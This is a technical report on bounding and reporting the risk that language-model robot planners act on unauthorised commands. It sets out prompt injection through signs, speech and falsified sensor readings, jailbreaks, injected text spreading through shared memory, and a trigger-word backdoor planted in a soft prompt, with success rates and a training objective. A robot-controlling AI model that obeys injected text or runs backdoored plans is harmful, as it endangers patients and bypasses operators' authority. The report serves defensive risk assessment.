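# Bounding and Reporting Residual Risk from Language-Model-Generated Commands in Robot Control

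## How a language model controls a robot, and what residual risk means

A language-model-controlled robot uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn ordinary instructions into movement. Older industrial robots repeated a fixed program, usually inside a cage, and engineers could work out beforehand everywhere the arm would go. Newer robots generate a plan for each request. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes them moving into hospitals and homes, where a cage is no use because the robot generates its actions as it goes. A pharmacist can send such a robot somewhere without writing any code, but other people's words can also reach the model, and some of those people may want to send the robot somewhere else.

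The planner is a language model that turns instructions and observations into proposed actions. It may be a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. Residual risk is the risk that remains after makers and users have added their protections. Bounding that risk starts with knowing how words become commands that move the robot.

### One command, from a notice to the wheels

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital delivery robot whose only approved job is to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors for this job, but the approval does not cover entering private offices, recording video, carrying a different package or going to any other station. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and packages should go to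 Station 103. The planner treats the notice as an update to the job and plans a route to Station 103. The notice could be malicious, out of date or genuine.

Two works together cover most of the steps from a language model's input to a robot's movement. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the data flows of a ground robot whose planner runs in the cloud. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a smaller chain built in simulation. Both designs involve a good deal of trust, which in security means acting on an input without checking it.

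**Instruction and sensor input.** The operator's request comes in through a user interface, which can check a login and the form of the request but cannot judge its intent. The notice comes in through the camera, and in Dorzhiev's chain a text-recognition program passes on any lettering it finds. Laser scans are also turned into text by a program that sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions and writes out which directions are clear and which have something close by. All this software treats its input as genuine, including the text on signs, regardless of who put them up.

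**Prompt.** A program then combines the task, the scene description, stored notes from earlier steps and the developer's standing rules into one text. The trouble arguably starts here, because the operator's instruction and the notice came through separate channels of known origin but are now just words in the same text. If the program also saves the notice's content to memory, that content can reappear in later planning cycles after someone has taken the notice down.

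The planner is the language model, which receives the prompt and returns a plan. Nagaraja and colleagues treat it as an untrusted adviser. They also point out that a cloud model may call outside services while it works, and the hospital's software would have no record of what those services returned.

**Parser.** Next, a program converts the plan into commands the robot can run, by looking up each step in a library of skills or, in Dorzhiev's case, by matching a label such as MOVE_ZONE_A to a fixed velocity. The parser checks only the form of a step, so it would accept "Deliver to Station 103" even if that were the wrong instruction.

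**Middleware.** ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a set of libraries that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. One program publishes to a named channel, called a topic, and others subscribe to it. Velocity commands go to a topic named /cmd_vel, as a forward speed and a turning rate. A default installation does not authenticate publishers, so any program with access to the robot's internal network can send a velocity. Dorzhiev calls this the common configuration in practice and notes that enabling ROS 2's security features would prevent unauthenticated publishing. A real delivery robot would more likely send a destination to navigation software, which would produce the velocities. Either way, from about this point the commands contain only numbers and no longer include the station's name.

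**Controller and motor.** The low-level controller turns those numbers into wheel speeds. For a base with two driven wheels of radius $r$ set a distance $b$ apart, a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$ require

$$\omega_{\text{left}} = \frac{v - \omega b/2}{r}, \qquad \omega_{\text{right}} = \frac{v + \omega b/2}{r}.$$

That arithmetic is the same regardless of where the request for the trip came from. The motors then move, the sensors measure the result, and the next planning cycle begins, quite possibly with the notice still in view.

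Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that in their design no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training. They analysed a diagram rather than a working machine, and a given product may well have checks that the diagram lacks. Still, the diagram fairly represents a system built by connecting the parts and adding nothing else.

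### What different planners hand over

The chain above assumes a planner that picks from a list of ready-made skills. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives SayCan as the standard case. A language model rates how well each skill suits the request, and a second learned model estimates how feasible each skill is at that moment. The robot can only use skills in the library, which limits what users can ask for but makes its actions easier to check.

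Other planners write code. In Code as Policies, covered in the same survey, the model generates a program that calls perception and control functions, with loops, conditions and numerical parameters. The program's behavior can depend on what the camera sees while it runs, so reading the code beforehand may not show what it will do, and a check has to examine each call as it happens. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) points out that newer coding agents control the robot from the same place where they use the web, the file system and the desktop, so hostile text can reach them in many more ways.

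Vision-language-action models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, learn from demonstrations to map images and an instruction to robot actions without an intermediate plan. General-purpose agents can work in a similar way. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists "direct control", in which the agent observes the scene and outputs each action itself, as one of three approaches. In the hospital example, if the output is only motion, the words "Station 103" may never appear where a checking program could find them. Limits on speed and force work as well as before, but the program has to infer the destination from where the robot is heading.

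### Unauthorised and unsafe commands

If somebody put the notice up to divert the robot, it is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker places in content the planner reads. Dorzhiev also applies the term to falsified sensor readings, because those become prompt text too. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) adds that a jailbreak on a robot must also produce commands the machine can execute. The two terms overlap in the literature, but the difference matters here because models are not trained to refuse deliveries to Station 103, so better refusals would not help this hospital.

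Nor would better collision avoidance. The robot can reach Station 103 at walking pace without touching anyone. The command is unauthorised, meaning outside what the responsible operator approved, and it is not unsafe, meaning it breaks no physical safety condition. Chepuri and Srivastava write these as two separate tests. Let $s$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ a proposed action and $t$ the time. Then

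$$a \text{ is safe if } \mathcal{S}(s,a)=1, \qquad a \text{ is authorised if } a \in \Pi_M(s,t),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the safety rule and $\Pi_M(s,t)$ is the set of actions that mission $M$ permits in that state at that time. A whole run passes a test only if every action in it does. A robot that goes to the right station but switches on its video recorder along the way has left its mission.

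An authorised command can also be unsafe. The robot is authorised to drive to Station 101 along the approved corridor, but doing so becomes unsafe when a patient steps in front of it. Huang and colleagues give the more general example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Safety therefore depends on the physical state, whereas authority depends on a record of what someone approved. At 14:31, for example, the delivery to Station 101 is no longer authorised, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

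The robot should not refuse every change of plan, since stations do sometimes close. Chepuri and Srivastava would have it stop, ask the operator, or accept an update that the operator has separately signed. They count the robot's ability to keep making useful progress as a third question, beside safety and authority. This matters because a robot stopped in a corridor may be carrying medicine that someone needs.

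### Hazard, harm, risk and what remains

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the edition in force, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the "risk remaining after protective measures have been implemented". The standard distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after everyone's, and patients are exposed to the latter.

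In the hospital, the moving, loaded robot is a hazard. A visitor walking beside it is in a hazardous situation, a failure to brake is a hazardous event, and a broken ankle is harm. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical national edition, says the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. It gives no formula for combining these factors and states that many assessments will have to remain qualitative.

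An attack mainly changes how likely a hazardous event is. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision that later failed its vote, states that a cybersecurity breach "does not introduce new hazards" but can trigger hazardous events. The robot could already hit someone, and an attacker changes how often it does. An attacker who waits for visiting hours also increases people's exposure to the hazard.

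These definitions don't fit the wrong delivery well. A package at Station 103 is not an injury, though a missed dose might lead to one, and the 2010 edition leaves out damage to property. A hospital that applied the wording strictly could therefore report a low residual risk for a robot that anyone with a printer can redirect. According to a note in the 2025 draft, the same process can be just as effective for other kinds of risk. It makes sense to use it that way and count unauthorised commands separately from injuries.

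ISO 12100 also fixes the order in which a designer reduces risk:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks it. A light, slow robot with no arm cannot do much damage whatever its planner proposes.
2. Safeguards, such as guards and devices that detect people, deal with what design could not remove, together with complementary measures such as an emergency stop.
3. Information for use tells people about the risks that are left.

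The 2025 draft puts the steps in this order because a machine's built-in characteristics tend to stay effective, while safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may ignore instructions. Under the draft, information is no substitute for the other two steps. The user then adds supervision, working procedures and training. For this robot, the user in ISO's sense is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work. The deployer also has some of the disclosure duties that the law attaches to the third step.

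### Why an attacker is different from a worn brake

The standard recommends using reliability statistics and accident history to estimate how often a hazardous event will occur. This works for brakes because they wear out and fail at some rate per thousand hours, and that rate does not depend on whether anyone wants to harm the hospital. If enough brakes are tested, their average failure rate predicts future failures reasonably well.

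An attacker who wants the robot to go to Station 103 chooses the wording of a notice and where and when to post it. If one notice fails, they can print another. Once they find one that works, they can use it again on every robot with the same planner. Dorzhiev reports results for fifteen pairings of model and attack wording, each run a hundred times, and fourteen of them succeeded either every time or never. An average success rate across wordings therefore depends on which wordings the researcher chose, but an attacker needs only one that works.

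How quickly they find it depends on what they know. Chepuri and Srivastava distinguish an outsider who sees only the robot's plan and whether it went ahead, someone who also knows the general design, and someone who knows the complete policy and lacks only secrets such as the signing keys. All three are adaptive attackers, who change the attack after observing how the system responds. A success rate means little until one of them is attached to it. For a single job,

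$$P(\text{successful attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt, type of attacker}).$$

A laboratory can measure the second factor but not the first, which depends on who is in the building and what they want. A record without accidents is also weak evidence of low risk, as ISO 12100 already warns for machines that nobody is trying to fool.

The standard does not yet clearly cover such people. Its 2010 edition covers misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", and it is debatable whether forging a notice qualifies. The 2025 draft excludes illegal misuse from the assessment but requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that a third draft was released for public comment on 1 August 2026 and that its list of hazardous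 events still includes none caused by a cyber attack. DIN's German listing, *Safety of machinery* (2026), gives 14 September as the deadline for comments.

### Where scanners, gates and interlocks sit

A scanner is a filter that checks inputs or outputs for signs of an attack. A gate is a check outside the planner that compares each proposed action with a policy and allows or blocks it. An interlock is a safety function below the planner that stops or limits motion regardless of the command it receives. Machinery engineers often use "interlock" more narrowly, for a device that keeps a machine from running while its guard is open, but for a mobile robot the useful sense also includes speed and force limits.

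| Point on the chain | What the redirection looks like there | Protection that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Camera text, before the prompt | A sentence about Station 103 | Scanner on inputs |
| Planner's reply | A plan that names Station 103 | Scanner on outputs |
| Between parser and middleware | A structured action: package, destination, limits | Gate |
| Controller and motor | Wheel speeds and current | Interlock |

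The gate comes after the parser because some planners output code and others free text, and a policy needs one fixed format to compare against. This is also about the last point where the destination can still be read. An interlock will let the robot go to Station 103, as it should, and will stop it from running someone over on the way.

Gates and interlocks are both enforcement layers because each can keep a command from reaching the motors. A scanner can discard a suspicious input but has no control over an input after letting it through. A program can bypass a gate by publishing straight to an open velocity topic. A gate can also apply its policy correctly to false information about the robot's surroundings. Dorzhiev notes that when range readings are falsified, the planner issues exactly the commands that the reported surroundings call for, and the logs look consistent afterwards. A gate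 or an interlock that relies on those same readings will let those commands through. Barez asks for layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such layers need information about the corridor from a source the attacker has not already compromised.

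## How hostile input becomes an unauthorised command

An attacker's options against the hospital robot depend on what they can reach. Pinning up a notice requires a visit to the ward. Falsifying range readings requires access to the robot's internal systems, and planting a backdoor requires access to the planner's training, perhaps months before the robot arrives. These attacks enter the chain from input to command at different stages, so a protection against one may not stop another.

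| Route | Access the attacker needs | Where the chain accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| Operator text | A user's login, or a way to alter tasks on their way to the robot | User interface |
| Visible text | A spot in view of a camera | Text recognition, or the planner itself if it takes images |
| Speech | A spot within range of a microphone | Speech-to-text program |
| Sensor data | A program on the robot's internal network, or hardware on a sensor cable | The program that writes readings into the prompt |
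| Shared memory | Any route above, into one robot of a team | The prompt or memory that the robots share |
| Backdoor | The training data or the tuning process, and later a way to get a trigger word into a request | The planner's own parameters |

### Operator text

The oldest results are jailbreaks from 2024, in which the attacker is the user. RoboPAIR automated the attack by using one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the robot's model accepted it and returned commands that the controller could run. Dorzhiev puts its success rate at 100%, from tests of five attempts each. BadRobot jailbroke robots that handle objects by talking to them. The models behind RoboPAIR's robots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date, but the two attacks showed that a user could make a robot carry out motions its model was trained to refuse.

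A forged task is a greater concern for the hospital than a jailbreak. The threat model by Nagaraja and colleagues includes an attacker on the network who intercepts an operator's request and adds a line that blends in with the rest. Every downstream component then processes the added line as part of the operator's request.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, measured how much that position helps an attacker. They tested LLaMAR, a research system that plans for household robots, in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini as the planner. They put the same hostile text either in the task itself or in the robot's observations, as though the robot had read it on a notice. One goal was to break two objects, and the other was to complete four dependent steps that ended with a knife shut inside a microwave. They scored each attack by the share of the attacker's steps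 that the simulator confirmed, so a score of 50% can mean that every run completed half of the steps.

For the two-step goal, it made little difference whether the hostile text was in the task or arrived as an observation. With three of Nagaraja and colleagues' five wordings, the robot completed between 50% and 70% of the steps either way. For the four-step goal, those three wordings averaged 45% when the text was in the task and 15% when it arrived as an observation. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the gap to LLaMAR's design, which calls the model separately to set subtasks, choose actions and judge whether the work is complete. All three calls receive the task, but a hostile observation reaches only the call that chooses actions, and the legitimate subtasks keep directing the robot back to its assigned work. This can't fully explain the gap, because in some of their later two-robot runs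 the call that sets subtasks also picked up the hostile observation.

When the model proposed one of the attacker's actions, the simulator nearly always carried it out. In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs, the robot did what the attacker wanted and also finished its own task, so a supervisor who checked only for completed deliveries would not have noticed the attack.

### Visible text

An attack through a sign requires no login. UC Santa Cruz describes CHAI, an attack in which text on signs, posters or other objects works as an instruction to the AI that reads it. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), CHAI searches systematically for its wording. If one wording fails, the attacker can therefore use a program to generate another.

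The most detailed attack success rates come from RIPA, Dorzhiev's tests on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot reads a label and drives to zone A or zone B. In an attack, the label mentions zone A but also carries hostile text pointing to zone B, and the attack succeeds if the resulting velocity command sends the robot towards B. Dorzhiev tested three wordings of the hostile text. One is an open order to the planner to drop its instructions, and the other two imitate the formatting of messages from the system. Each wording was run 100 times on each of five models, with the models' randomness set to zero and no safety filters from the providers.

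| Model | Parameters (billions) | Open override | Imitated system line | Imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284, about 13 active | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a clean label, every model drove to zone A every time. The fifteen attack results average 83.5%, but that figure does not represent any single model in the table. Size clearly did not protect the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which failed on a wording that its 8-billion-parameter relative ignored. Little more can be concluded about size, because Dorzhiev tested one model per size and the models also differ in family, training and, in DeepSeek's case, host. The two zeros are less reassuring than they look.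 Dorzhiev suspects that these models learned to distrust particular phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and that text without those phrases gets past them. Dorzhiev did not test this guess, but the 100% scores beside the zeros fit it well.

Dorzhiev treats the 61% as the only result that is not all-or-nothing, but DeepSeek's results were 99% and 93%. In 15 of the 100 runs behind the 61%, the model's server took more than eight seconds to answer. Dorzhiev counted these runs as failed attacks, although a slow server is not much of a defence. Among the 85 runs that got an answer, the attack succeeded in 61, or about 72%.

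In a real corridor, the text recognition step probably would not block the attack. It recovered the hostile wording from every attack image Dorzhiev gave it, including a blurred one, although these were software-drawn images, not photos taken at an angle under hospital lighting. The difference in task is a bigger caveat to applying these results to the hospital robot. RIPA's robot gets its orders from the label, so the legitimate and hostile instructions arrive through the same channel, in the same sentence or the next, and the planner has little reason to prefer the legitimate one. The hospital robot, by contrast, has a separate order from an operator.

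The kitchen tests separate hostile text in an observation from hostile text in the task, and the results are more mixed. Given a demand with no cover story, GPT-4o-mini completed 20% of the attacker's steps when the demand was an observation and 50% when it was part of the task, so the model made some distinction between its instructions and other text it read. A little social engineering mostly removed that distinction. When an observation contained a notice presenting the destructive act as a response to a kitchen hazard, the model completed 70% of the steps.

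One of the kitchen wordings closely resembles the notice about Station 103. It stated that the robot's destination was unusable and named another place for the items. In nine of ten runs the robot stopped delivering to the fridge but failed to deliver to the alternative. It had to find the new container and get the food into it, whereas RIPA's robot only had to pick a different label. The hospital's delivery robot is probably closer to RIPA's, because changing its destination means changing a single field, and the navigation software does the rest.

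The harm can also remain after the attack ends. When the attacker targeted a mug that the robot was supposed to put away, the robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to put it away. In many of those runs, the robot then resumed its normal work with one fewer item to deliver.

### Speech

A spoken attack can still succeed after a speech-to-text program transcribes it. Dorzhiev synthesised each of the three hostile wordings as audio, transcribed it once with Whisper, and gave that transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The first two wordings succeeded in all 30 runs and the third in 29. A slow server again caused the one failure.

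Whisper transcribed the third wording with a word error rate of 91.7% and destroyed its imitation formatting. As typed text, the same wording had a success rate of only 61% on the same model. The comparison is loose because all 30 spoken runs share one transcript, but the garbling evidently didn't weaken the attack, since the planner needed only the gist, and it may even have removed something that had made the attack less effective. Clean synthetic speech is easier to transcribe than a voice across a busy ward, and the runs don't show how often a microphone there would pick up the sentence at all.

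At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated an attack on a physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 as its models. According to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, the attackers used only the robot's own camera and microphone, without stolen credentials or altered firmware. Phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and could shift the robot towards more aggressive behavior. A QR code containing an instruction to run at a person also changed what the robot did.

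The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a real machine with a recent robotics model, but Antipov gives no success rates. The failures BT6 lists include a robot moving against its task, taking the attacker's word over the operator's, and ignoring, delaying or reinterpreting later commands because of something it heard earlier. The last of these could be the worst for a hospital, since most plans for dealing with a misbehaving robot start with somebody telling it to stop.

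BT6 also reported that the Go2's firmware contained, before any attack, a skill whose name refers to attacking people and a separate command that switches off obstacle avoidance.

### Sensor data written into the prompt

An attacker could use prompt injection to reach a robot's internal network and gain the access that attacks on range readings seem to require. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu, Xu and Xiao) describes a prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree robots that led to root-level remote code execution, which means running any program with full control of the computer.

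In Dorzhiev's third set of tests, the attacker runs a program that publishes false laser scans ten times a second. The robot's own software turns these scans into a description of the surroundings and places it in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that also holds the developer's standing rules. Dorzhiev tried three false patterns, 30 times each, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All 90 runs produced the action the attacker wanted. One pattern made the robot turn left, and the other two only made it stop.

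The result of ninety out of ninety shows almost no extra danger to a robot with an open network. As Dorzhiev says, the attacker's program could also publish to the velocity topic on a default ROS 2 network, skipping the planner and driving the robot directly.

The test does show something narrower, that the planner acts on a sensor description without comparing it with anything else. It could not have shown this if the attacker had sent velocities directly, because the planner would not have been involved. Dorzhiev expected the result, since the design gives the planner nothing to compare the description with. A planner told that there is an obstacle ahead ought to turn, and a much more capable model with the same prompt would presumably do the same, so the 100% reflects the robot's design more than the model's judgement. Only one pattern shows the model itself reasoning badly. In that pattern,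 seven of the eight sectors reported something close, and the robot stopped even though the way ahead was clear.

The result also matters when an attacker cannot reach the velocity topic. A deployer might restrict who can send velocities but leave the sensor topics open. The threat model by Nagaraja and colleagues includes an attacker with sustained physical access who fits hardware between a sensor and the onboard computer to alter raw readings without software privileges. Authentication between programs would not catch this, because the robot's own trusted program would publish the altered readings under its own name.

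### Shared prompts and shared memory

A hospital with several robots may use one planner to coordinate them all, in which case an attacker needs to reach only one robot. By default, LLaMAR sends every robot's observations to the model in a single call, which returns an action for each robot. Hostile text that one robot reads is therefore in the model's input when it chooses actions for the others.

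Nagaraja and colleagues planted text in the observations of the first of two robots and left the second robot's observations clean. The second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in each of five runs. When they planted the text in the second robot's observations instead, the first robot was unaffected in all five runs. They attribute this to the order of the prompt, because the model chooses the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's observations. In a team of three, text planted in the first robot's observations affected each of the other two robots in three of five runs, while text planted in the last robot's observations affected neither.

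These samples are very small. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the first of these conditions later in the study, without deliberately changing anything, the second robot was affected in three of five runs rather than all five. The direction of the effect looks solid, but neither 100% nor 60% is reliable enough to use in a risk calculation.

Surprisingly, the robot that had read the hostile text mostly did its assigned job, averaging 0.6 hostile actions per run, while its teammate, which had not read the text, averaged 2.0. An investigator who checked the logs of the robot that broke the crockery would find nothing wrong with its inputs.

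In that test, giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread from three runs in five to none. The robot that had read the text still obeyed it, and the team still completed half of the attacker's steps. The robots also still shared a memory, through which hostile text could spread. A more carefully tailored text entered that memory in all five runs. It appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four runs and led that robot to take a hostile action in one, after it had finished its task. Having an unfinished task seems to have kept the robot to its proper work, even when its stated reasons had become strange. In two of the other runs, the robot also finished early, but it used the remaining steps for unassigned actions, such as opening cabinets, and did nothing hostile.

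### A backdoor planted in training

The routes described so far all involve a planner that is itself sound. Nagaraja and colleagues, like many others, explicitly exclude tampering with training from their threat model. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University study accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, examines such tampering.

Their attacker cannot touch the large model, which sits on somebody else's server, or the robot's hardware. The target is a soft prompt, a short run of learned numbers that a robot company trains for its own line of work and places in front of every request. The attacker either supplies the training data for it or has access to the tuning process. Write $F$ for the large model, $P$ for the soft prompt, $x$ for a request and $y$ for the proper plan. Let $\tau$ be a trigger word and $y_t$ the attacker's plan. In simplified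 form, training then looks for the $P$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(P \oplus x),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(P \oplus x \oplus \tau),\,y_t)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of input and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's plan is from the wanted one. The first term keeps the robot well behaved on ordinary requests, and the second ties the trigger to the harmful plan. Because both are part of the same objective, good behavior in ordinary tests is something the attacker has trained for.

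Al Nahian and colleagues tried this on seven models, from GPT-2-Large to Llama-3.1-8B, using two trigger words for each and poisoning a tenth of the training data. With a trigger present, the harmful steps appeared in the plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, the planners passed the check for safe behavior at least 99.4% of the time, and on average their plans did no worse in a household simulator than those of untampered planners. All of them would therefore have passed an acceptance test made up of ordinary deliveries.

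Trying odd words at random would not help much either. With twenty planted triggers, a word that was not a trigger set off the harmful plan only 1.6% of the time. When Al Nahian and colleagues chose ten triggers by the cruder methods of earlier work, the figure was 71.6%, so a tester trying random words would have found the problem quickly.

The high success rates refer to written plans. To show that a machine could execute one, the group ran a backdoored planner on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, but this demonstration has no success rate. The attacker also needs the trigger word to appear in a request, so a backdoor in the hospital's planner would do nothing until somebody typed or spoke the word. The chance that a trigger works is much less uncertain than who supplied the training data, which a deployer would need to know and cannot learn from attack runs.

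### Stronger models, and rates from text agents

These percentages all come from models below the frontier. RIPA's five are small or mid-tier, the kitchen robots ran on GPT-4o-mini, and MuTRAP's largest has eight billion parameters. Better models may well do better, but they are not immune. In *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, an article filed under Gemini, Claude and GPT-6, Antipov (2026) reported on visual tricks against five AI systems and wrote that even the most cautious of them was not fully protected. In the headline case, a blurred spot on the camera leads a robot to grab a knife. The spot contains no instruction, so a model that is very good at ignoring hostile text could still be fooled by it.

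Much of the work on prompt injection concerns software agents that read web pages and email. AgentDojo, a well-known benchmark of this kind, includes no physical robots, as Dorzhiev notes. How far such results apply to robots depends on how the hostile input reaches the planner. Visible text and speech usually become ordinary prompt text before they reach the planner, which then faces much the same problem as a software agent reading a hostile web page. A model that often obeys instructions planted in web pages will probably also obey instructions on a notice in a corridor.

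A low attack success rate on web pages is harder to transfer to robots. In the kitchen tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, one hostile notice led the robot to complete 50% of the attacker's steps while it was putting food in the fridge and 90% while it was slicing food, with the same model and wording. They attribute the difference to the slicing task, which took the robot past one of the objects that the attacker wanted broken. Results also depended on where the text enters the prompt, how many steps the attacker needs and whether several robots share a call, and these sometimes mattered more than the wording. A text-agent benchmark holds most of these factors fixed or does not have them. The comparison may also err in the other direction, because Dorzhiev ran the models in RIPA without the providers' own filters, which might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

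A developer's published injection rate is somewhat relevant to the notice about Station 103 if the hospital runs the same version of the model with the same safeguards. It has very little relevance to falsified range readings, because the planner can reason correctly from them and still do what the attacker wants. It also doesn't cover a backdoored soft prompt, which a robot company may have added after the model's developer finished testing.

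## Estimating and bounding an attack success rate

When a laboratory reports that an attack worked in 61 of 100 runs, it has estimated a probability, and a deployer needs to know which probability before using the figure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) specify it with three choices: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. For the hospital robot, success might mean setting off towards Station 103, the goals might include swapping the package as well as changing the station, and the attacker might get to try one notice or thirty.

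### What counts as one trial

The phrase "attack success rate" can cover at least four different rates.

| Unit | What the rate means | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | How often one reading of one hostile input produces the attacker's action | Many runs of the same input |
| Attack text | What share of hostile wordings work | Many different wordings |
| Mission | How often a delivery that meets an attack goes wrong | Complete runs, counting every reading of the notice |
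| Operating hour | How often attacks succeed in service | Attempts per hour, which depends on who is in the building |

An attacker's notice on a wall can make the success rate per mission much higher than the rate per attempt, because the planner rereads the notice in every planning cycle. If a cycle takes two seconds and the notice stays in view for a minute, the attacker gets 30 attempts in one delivery mission without further effort.

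The number of hijackings per hour is the number of attempts per hour multiplied by the success rate per attempt. If a robot runs for $T$ hours without a hijacking, its hijacking rate is below about $3/T$ per hour at 95% confidence. A year of continuous running without a hijacking therefore gives an upper limit of about one per 2,900 hours. That limit covers only the attacks that people tried during the year, and there may have been none.

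The stage at which an attack is counted as a success matters as much as the unit. In RIPA, Dorzhiev counted a success when the velocity command pointed towards the wrong zone, one step before the motors. Chepuri and Srivastava measured at two stages: when the planner proposed an action outside the mission, and when a gate accepted or rejected it. Their 240 attack runs produced 109 such proposals, and the gate rejected all of them. The planner and gate together therefore had no failures in 240 runs, and the gate alone had none in 109 proposals. The gate's figure is safer to apply to another robot because the combined figure depends heavily on which planner a hospital buys. In 120 runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 23 of the proposals and Qwen2.5 7B produced 86.

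Somebody or something also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The problem gets worse as rates get smaller. If the true rate is one in a thousand and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 1.1%, roughly ten times too high. If the judge instead misses half the successes, the upper bound on the true rate after a test with no recorded successes doubles. RIPA's judge was a velocity threshold,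 which leaves little room for either mistake, but a language model grading written plans could easily make either.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose that $n$ trials are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability $p$. The number of successes $X$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x) = \binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The observed share $\hat p = x/n$ is the natural estimate of $p$. Two intervals around it are in common use. The Wilson interval is

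$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval has no such neat formula. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which a count of $x$ or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which a count of $x$ or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Wilson intervals are usually narrower and contain the true value about 95% of the time on average, though sometimes less. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain it at least 95% of the time whatever $p$ is, which makes them the better choice for a safety claim.

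For RIPA's 61 successes in 100, the Wilson interval is 51.2% to 70.0% and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 50.7% to 70.6%. If the true rate is 61%, the probability that five trials all succeed is $0.61^5$, or about 8%. Dorzhiev reports that this happened, so the attack looked certain to work after five runs but not after a hundred. Five successes in five give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 48% to 100%, so RoboPAIR's perfect score with five attempts per condition is compatible with an attack that fails half the time.

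Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, which is a sensible minimum for a rate well away from 0% and 100%. More runs would not settle whether to count the 15 in which the server answered too late, because that depends on how the rate is defined. Excluding them raises the Wilson interval to 61–80%, a shift as large as the sampling error.

Protective measures usually produce a different kind of result, a run of trials with no failure at all. The largest $p$ compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

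$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. This is the upper confidence bound for a test without failures.

| Result | Upper bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms in 20 ordinary commands (Dorzhiev) | 13.9% | 15% |
| No failures in 109 proposals (Chepuri and Srivastava) | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| No failures in 300 trials | 1.0% | 1% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.1% | 0.1% |

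The filter with no false alarms in 20 trials could still be stopping one legitimate delivery in eight. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent trials with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, because the bound for one failure in $n$ trials is roughly $4.74/n$. If developers fix the fault that caused the failure, they have a new system and must start the count again.

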